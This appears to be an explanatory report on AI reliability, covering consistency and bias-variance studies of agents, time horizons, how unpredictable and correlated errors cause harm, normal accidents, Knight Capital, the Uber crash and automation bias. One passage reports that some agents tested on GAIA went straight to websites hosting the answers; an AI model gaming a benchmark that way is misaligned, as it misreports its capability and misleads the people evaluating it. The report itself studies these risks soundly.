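The improvement in reliability looks smaller or larger depending partly on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku had an average accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable agent had 74.6% and 0.87. Reliability had less room to rise, since most agents already scored above 0.9 for robustness. Between the two agents, the error rate fell by 70% and reliability's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 fell by 58%. Reliability still improved less by this measure, but the difference was much narrower than in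 the headline comparison.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first draft, that a straight line through the results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect, so their reliability still needs to be measured separately from their capability. They accept that a model that is never wrong is perfectly consistent and can safely claim to be certain. In the blog post, they estimate that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before its reliability stopped mattering.

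The paper's own results partly support the objection, since the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The objection looks weakest for consistency. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the GAIA questions correctly and scored 0.60 for outcome consistency, while an agent only six points more accurate scored 0.84. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

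The paper lists several limitations. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of the work that agents do, and the team tested each with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and a language model judged the rule-breaking. The team also set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes one source of randomness, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

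Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency, warns that wrong answer keys in a benchmark distort calibration scores more than they distort accuracy. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. The Princeton team also found that some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted the GAIA answers, and blocked those sites for the final version.

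Reliability engineers want to know the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which none of these scores gives. Pan and colleagues argue that estimating it requires an agreed definition of failure, which AI researchers don't have yet. For example, if an agent can't support its conclusion and passes the case to a person, Pan and colleagues would count that as a success, but a benchmark that checks only the final answer would count it as a failure. Reports of real incidents usually don't give this probability either, because they rarely record how often people used the system. Twenty wrong refunds would be much more worrying in 1,000 calls than in ten million.

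### Repeated errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is random. They use a standard result from statistics, which splits the error of repeated attempts into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

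One measure is "error-incoherence", the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if nearly all its error is scatter.

Two models could each get 30% of their answers wrong on a set of 100 questions. The first always fails the same 30 questions and gets the other 70 right. The second has a 30% chance of failing any question, every time. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the target is 1. The second model's average on each question is 0.7, so its bias is 0.3, its squared bias is 0.09, and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

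| | Always fails the same 30 questions | Fails any question 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Squared bias (average) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Variance (average) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Variance share of error | 0 | 0.7 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Chance of five right answers in a row on a question picked at random | 70% | 17% |

The first model is much easier to manage once somebody has found the 30 questions it gets wrong. Until then, its failures can surprise people as much as the second model's. Running the second model several times and taking the most common answer would remove many of its errors, but doing the same with the first model would remove none.

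Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight Qwen3. They gave the models programming problems, questions about AI safety, and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they mainly used a version of the split based on probabilities, but the squared-error version gave similar results.

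On every type of task, the variance share was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning had a clearly higher variance share, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The researchers found the same pattern on programming tasks when they compared runs with more and fewer actions.

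When the researchers allowed models to reason more, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so limiting a model's reasoning would not necessarily make it more consistent. They suspect that the extra reasoning lets a model correct its mistakes. Within a fixed allowance, however, a long answer may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a science question worked better, reducing variance in proportion to the number of answers without changing bias. The method suits advice better than action, because an agent can't average a refund it has already issued with other possible actions.

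As the Qwen3 models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions came closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a greater share of the remaining error was random.

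The variance share of a model's error can rise even as its answers become more consistent. If the second model in the table improved from 70% to 90% accuracy on every question, its variance would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, but the variance share of its error would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. A model that is "more incoherent" in the paper's sense therefore has a larger share of random error, but it may make far fewer errors overall.

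The models in these tests date from 2025, but the Princeton scores allow a rough check on a newer one. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, average variance equals (1 − outcome consistency) ÷ 4. On GAIA, the variance share is about 5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 27% for GPT-5.5, though both figures are slightly low because there were only five runs. GPT-5.5's variance was also higher in absolute terms, at 0.10 compared with 0.04. The most accurate agent also had a variance of 0.04, so more accurate models aren't necessarily more erratic.

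Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are some evidence for this, but the tasks mostly had clear right answers, and they doubt that training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. Bias also needn't involve a goal, as with the skin-lesion model that made a systematic mistake by relying on surgical ink.

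### What time horizons leave out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its March 2025 paper on time horizons, METR estimated that the best model had a horizon of about an hour on a set of mostly software tasks, and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Horizons have grown much longer since.

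This is rapid progress, but a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model will reliably do a day's work, because by definition it fails half the tasks of that length. One model might always complete the same half and always fail the rest. Its outcome consistency would be 1, and a manager could learn which jobs to give it. Another model with the same horizon might have a 50% chance of completing each task. Its outcome consistency would be 0, and it would have a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The horizon also doesn't measure whether the model detected its failures or how serious they were, which could range from a missing file to a deleted database.

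Most offices would want a success rate well above 50%, which a model achieves only on shorter tasks. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks would imply a 90% rate on tasks of about 73 minutes and a 99% rate on tasks of about seven minutes. Real failures probably don't follow this pattern, since some tasks have one hard step and others give the agent a chance to recover. An office would therefore have to measure the higher success rates on its own work.

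## How unpredictable errors lead to harm

The harm to expect from an automated decision system is roughly the product of four numbers:

expected harm = cases × error rate × chance that an error goes uncaught × severity

Severity is the average damage done by an error that nobody catches. If the benefits office decides 10,000 claims, gets 5% of them wrong and misses half of those errors, and each missed error costs a claimant £200, the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × £200, or £50,000. An accuracy test measures only the error rate. Unpredictability can raise the other terms, most directly the chance that an error goes uncaught, without changing that rate.

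Suppose software makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. Reviewers can check 1,000 cases and catch 80% of the errors in them. If all the errors fall in a group of 1,000 cases that staff can recognise in advance, such as people who have recently moved house, the reviewers check that group, catch 400 errors and miss 100. If the errors are spread evenly and staff can't tell which cases are likely to contain them, any 1,000 cases will contain about 50. The reviewers catch 40 of those, leaving 460 uncaught. The software is 95% accurate in both situations, but the evenly spread errors do 4.6 times as much harm.

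Better reviewers would hardly help, because even if they caught every error in the cases they checked, they would still miss 450 of the evenly spread ones. To get the number of missed errors down to 100, the office would have to check all 10,000 cases or cut the software's error rate from 5% to about 1.1%.

| Cases checked | Uncaught errors, all in a recognisable group | Uncaught errors, evenly spread | Difference |
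|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 460 | 496 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 460 | 360 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Knowing where the errors are helps an office most when it has enough reviewers to check the suspicious group and little else. The knowledge doesn't help if the office has almost no reviewers or has enough to check everything.

The staff also have to know beforehand which group the errors fall in. If the errors all fall among people who have recently moved house but nobody has noticed, reviewers who pick cases at random will still catch only about 40. They might notice the pattern as they work, though, because about 100 of their 1,000 cases will involve recent movers, and half of those decisions will be wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, there would be no such pattern to notice.

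The figure of 460 may be too low because it assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors whether half the cases they check are wrong or only one in 20. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake may well check less carefully.

Unpredictability also makes it hard to estimate how severe errors will be. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, note that checking a sample of decisions by hand can show that a system behaves acceptably on average, but gives no confidence about extreme cases. If three decisions in every 1,000 were disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. The office could pass that check and still have 30 disasters among its 10,000 claims. At £100,000 each, these would cost £3 million, while the 460 ordinary errors, at £200 each, would cost £92,000.

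### Organisations that fail together

Imagine 20 benefits offices, each with software that has one bad month in every 20. If they all use different software, about one office fails in a typical month. If they share a model, all 20 fail in the same month and none fail in the other months. The average number of failures is the same, but the harm may be greater when they happen together. An appeals tribunal that can cope with appeals from two failing offices will fall far behind with 20, and claimants will go without money while they wait.

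Researchers call this reliance on a common model "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Buying from different suppliers protects against shared errors less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts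 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

Some of this agreement may have harmless explanations. Certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so people answering independently would also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake, which would happen most often to the most accurate models.

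Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Good recruiters would also agree on rejecting unsuitable people, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes. The result still shows how an error becomes more severe when firms share it. An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but this doesn't help if the other firms' software makes the same error.

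However, Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who found that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Firms fill about the same number of jobs in total, and the applicants they favour get several offers to choose from. Applicants whom every firm rejects do not share in this benefit.

Financial regulators worry about a similar problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that a weakness in widely used models could lead many banks and insurers to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit at the same time. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly. The Bank is running simulations with other countries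 to find out when AI trading agents would start to copy one another's moves.

### Errors that are too fast or too quiet

Losses also grow when a system acts faster than people can respond. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a fault and switch the system off, software that makes one wrong payment a minute will have made ten by then, and software that makes 100 a second will have made 60,000. Arnold and Toner list this kind of speed among the conditions that make serious AI accidents more likely.

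A slow system can do as much damage as a fast one if nobody notices the error. When a fault affects 50 claimants a week, an office that finds it after a fortnight has 100 cases to correct, while an office that finds it in the annual audit has 2,600. Each case can also become more serious, since a claimant who misses one payment may be able to borrow, but one who misses six may lose their home. How long an error lasts depends partly on who suffers from it, because people complain when their money stops but rarely when they receive money they shouldn't.

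### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small failures turn into large ones after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow attributed this to two properties of a system. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that no designer expected and no operator can work out in time. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that steps follow one another so closely that a local failure spreads before anyone can step in.

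Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to play safe. Two or more failures interact unexpectedly because the system is complex, and their effects spread because the system is tightly coupled. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, though they can be rare. Perrow recommends dividing a system into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. Where that is impossible and a failure could be catastrophic, as with existing nuclear plants, Perrow would shut the system down.

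Many famous disasters don't meet this definition. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because the people in charge did not act cautiously. The company that ran Fukushima eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

Researchers led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow by studying organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that handle dangerous technology but rarely have accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. The staff were technically expert, paid close attention to small problems and learned from them. In a crisis, the people who knew the equipment best made the decisions, even if that meant breaking a rule. The researchers concluded that an organisation with these habits can avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable.

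Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both theories. Perrow ranked aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but airliners seldom crash, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. He ranked mining fairly low, although it is very dangerous. Perrow had admitted that his rankings might be circular, since a good safety record may have made a system look loosely coupled.

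The reply to Perrow has a similar weakness. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Its safety record is therefore poor evidence that good habits among staff can make a tightly coupled system safe. The record supports Perrow's view that tight coupling makes accidents spread, but it weakens the idea that accidents are inevitable across whole industries. Engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a system, though looser coupling makes it slower and more expensive.

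Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups are overrated. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Confidence in this backup helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The program did not use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

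The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had traded enough shares. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to track when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed a new feature that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. Within 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

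Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees could see an enormous position growing in one account, but the monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or sound an alarm. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

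The loss from a trading error brought Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

The moved counter, the reused switch and the missed server would each have done little damage alone, so the case fits Perrow's account of complexity. It also shows tight coupling, and the SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". But it was not a normal accident by Perrow's definition, because Knight had not tried very hard to play safe. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but did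 not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

The account where positions built up that morning had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop trading. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, accumulated at an average of more than $2 million a second. An automatic stop at the limit would have ended the incident almost as soon as it began, even if nobody had foreseen the fault.

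### Random errors and repeated ones

Unpredictable errors can be less harmful than predictable ones, and consistent software has harmed thousands of people. Suppose software wrongly stops 5% of the monthly payments to 10,000 claimants, making 6,000 errors a year. If the errors are random, about 4,600 people will lose at least one payment, but only about 200 will lose three or more. If the software instead stops the same people's payments every month, 500 people will lose all 12. Most of the 4,600 could probably manage, but many of the 500 would be ruined.

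Random errors are also easier to reduce, by majority vote. If three programs each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the majority fails only 2.8% of the time. Voting reduces only variance, so it helps less when the programs share more of their error.

Programs written by language models tend to share many failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

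Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters tend to make the same errors. If the errors of ten forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is about as useful as averaging 10 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were about as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

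Voting among programs can still be worthwhile when their failures overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. This time AI coding agents wrote the programs. The researchers ran the 48 that passed a first screening on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance, and many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Yet voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, from 387 to 131. An office using this method would be in trouble only if it had relied on the much larger reduction expected from independent failures.

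### When unpredictability raises the risk

Severity can matter more than predictability. Suppose the office with 460 uncaught errors waits two weeks before stopping a payment, and 95% of the affected claimants get the decision reversed in that time. Only 23 people lose money. An office with 100 uncaught errors and no waiting period harms 100 people, although its software is much more predictable.

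When outputs are easy to check, it may not matter whether errors are predictable. If an officer could compare a flag with the claimant's payslip in a few seconds, the office could check all 10,000 cases, and 100 errors would slip through however they were spread across the cases. Mathematicians can use an AI model that often writes faulty proofs if they state each proof in a form that a computer can check and discard the ones that fail.

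Pan and colleagues similarly want the failures of AI systems to stay detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. But a limit has to cover the total harm. Knight had a control on the price of some individual orders, but no automatic limit on how much the whole firm could commit. An appeals process also has limited capacity, so it may work well for 460 errors spread over a year but fail if they all arrive in the same week.

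Unpredictability raises expected harm when reviewers can check only some cases, they have no way to know which ones to choose, and the damage from a missed error is hard to undo. The risk is greater still if one cause can produce many errors before anyone intervenes, whether because the system is fast, other organisations use the same model, or the victims have no way to complain. A tool that suggests wording for internal emails meets almost none of these conditions, since its user reads every suggestion and can delete it. An AI agent that can close any number of benefit claims overnight with no waiting period meets most of them.

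## Why people accept wrong answers from machines

The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, although they could have checked them against accurate instruments. Professionals do this too. In a simulated engine fire described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and three-quarters did so despite what the cockpit instruments showed. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

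Psychologists have two main explanations for why people accept wrong answers from machines. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues argued that people save effort by using the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey, in an influential 2010 review, attributed automation bias and complacency to overtrust. Saving effort fits the weak form of automation bias, where the officer never opens the payslip, while overtrust fits the strong form, where the officer reads the payslip and disregards it. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as similar to negligence and the strong form as an unjustified surrender of the officer's own judgement.

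Both explanations have some support. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that believing computers have superior judgement strongly predicted obedience when all the evidence was easy to see. When people had to look for the evidence, attention and effort mattered far more than belief. So an officer who accepts a wrong flag probably does so out of trust if the payslip is on the same screen, but through lack of effort if finding it means searching three databases.

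### Trust learned from success

A new officer who investigates 50 flagged claims and finds every flag correct will probably trust the software. That trust is partly justified, because software that is wrong 5% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right. But software that is wrong 1% of the time has a 61% chance of doing so, so the officer can't rule out that error rate. The 50 claims may also have included none from people with unusual jobs or pay cycles, whose claims the software is most likely to get wrong.

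A good reputation can lead the officer to trust a system before seeing any of its flags. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of existing attitudes and first impressions in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people in the US to check greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure right or wrong. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors.

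The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Perhaps they already had firm views about AI that three examples couldn't change. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall.

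Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave an advantage to people inclined to reject them. With software that is right 90% of the time, the same inclination would lead people to reject many correct answers, so the findings are not a good reason for offices to hire sceptics.

### Attention fades when errors are rare

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, gives the best-known account of why people monitor machines badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An employer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing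 what they are.

Bainbridge also describes a problem that paying attention can't solve. A company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because the operator can't repeat the calculations in time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An officer who has to approve a fraud score based on hundreds of records is in much the same position.

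On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

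By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, preventing it would have taken harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had left emergency braking to the operator and switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes. The operator, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

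The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, and described such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this puts too much blame on the operator. Green writes that the car had completed the test route 72 times without incident, so the loss of vigilance was inevitable, and that the word "complacency" wrongly implies that the fault lay in the operator's mind.

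The half-hour limit on attention can't explain a lapse within 19 minutes, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But that doesn't mean Uber could expect anyone to stay attentive through dozens of uneventful trips. The car's design depended on an attentive operator, yet the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would stop paying attention.

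### Checking takes effort

Even attentive people may skip tedious checks. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the participants only had to mark figures that were wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right ones. Those with the extra work corrected fewer figures and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as an example of how mental shortcuts lead to automation bias.

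The extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. People who did it also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

Some errors got through because participants didn't know enough to recognise them. They caught 82% of misprinted figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules about which emissions to count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Telling people to try harder won't help them catch errors they can't recognise. Jovchevski and colleagues would also not call it automation bias when people accept errors because their employer gives them an unreasonable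 workload.

### Confident answers

A chatbot's confident tone gives people another reason to accept a wrong answer. Human experts often hesitate or admit that a question is outside their field, which prompts the listener to think again. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes the researcher Steven Shaw as saying that AI sounds confident on almost any subject and shows few signs of doubt.

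*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant tried to solve seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked, and were free to ignore it. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer with a short explanation on a random selection of problems, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the rest.

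In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the problems. After consulting it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. The chatbot group's confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

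In the first experiment, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answer 79.8% of the time, a figure usually rounded to 80%. The rate was 73.2% across all three experiments, which included people who worked under time pressure or for money. Both figures count only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

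Neither figure measures how often the chatbot misled people, because the planted errors were ones people tend to make unaided. People without the chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. On the problems the chatbot got wrong, people who had it were 14 percentage points less accurate than people who didn't. They consulted it on 53% of those problems. If the whole drop came from these consultations, the chatbot changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 27% of them. In most of the remaining cases, people would probably have been wrong without it.

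Access to this very unreliable chatbot therefore helped on balance. If it was right about half the time, people with access got about 51% of the problems right, compared with 46% for people without it. On these figures, access would have been worthwhile if the chatbot was right at least 36% of the time. That break-even point could be much higher for a chatbot that made errors nobody would make alone.

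Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning. They also propose that AI acts as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. The experiments give only limited support to this theory. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever a participant followed a wrong answer, but some participants may have thought carefully and made the same mistake themselves. They also didn't vary how confident the chatbot sounded, so the experiments don't show how much its tone contributed.

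The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. This cut accuracy from 47% to 33% on a problem they did without the chatbot, and from 52% to 39% on problems where they could use it. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). However, an analysis of all three experiments found that people under time pressure were much less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one, doing so only 6% of the time. Correct answers from the chatbot offset the effect of the time limit. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of the problems right when its answer was correct.

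In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often as the others did, and they followed its right answers slightly more often.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed after consulting the chatbot | 80% | 58% |
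| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |

Pay and feedback clearly improved people's work, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from a chatbot that gave wrong answers. Accuracy was 12 percentage points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none when people worked without pay and feedback, and 19 points lower when they had them. The increase may be due to chance, because accuracy without the chatbot was measured on only one problem per person.

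The third experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus, with no feedback, and it had no meaningful effect. That suggests feedback matters more, but the bonus was 75 pence and went only to the most accurate 10%, so it may have been too small or too hard to win.

### Shared responsibility

People may also check less because they feel the machine is responsible for checking. After the flight simulation, Skitka asked participants whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for their tasks. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both omission and commission. But they answered after the task, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already made.

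A second person doesn't necessarily help. Skitka repeated the simulation with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for watching the instruments. On average, participants missed 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the individuals. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the events, the pair would have missed only about 10% of them, or about 0.6 of the six.

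Skitka had warned that this might happen, because people often put in less effort when they work in a group. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. The pairs in the simulation were also at a disadvantage because one member had to do multiplication problems while watching the instruments.

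Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must check every one. Teaching them about errors of omission and commission reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

### When checking is worth the cost

Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. Checking one output pays on average only if:

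error rate × chance of detecting an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an officer who checks the software's outputs detects 80% of errors, each error that gets through does £100 of damage, and each check costs £2 of the officer's time. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a check prevents £8 of damage on average (0.1 × 0.8 × £100), so it is worth doing. If 1% are wrong, a check prevents only £0.80 of damage, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 2.5%.

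Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. If an officer knows that the software is 99% accurate and that all errors cost about the same, accepting every output would be reasonable. The calculation goes wrong when the officer doesn't bear the loss. If an error costs the claimant £100, the officer might lose only a minute apologising, worth about 50 pence. At the 10% error rate, a check takes £2 of the officer's time and saves the officer an average of 4 pence. A self-interested officer would skip it, although it would prevent an average of £8 of harm to claimants.

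Participants in experiments often have nothing to lose either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this may explain much of the reported automation bias. According to the survey, five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. Three other studies tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine are a counterexample, although they were in a simulator and had less to lose than in a real aircraft.

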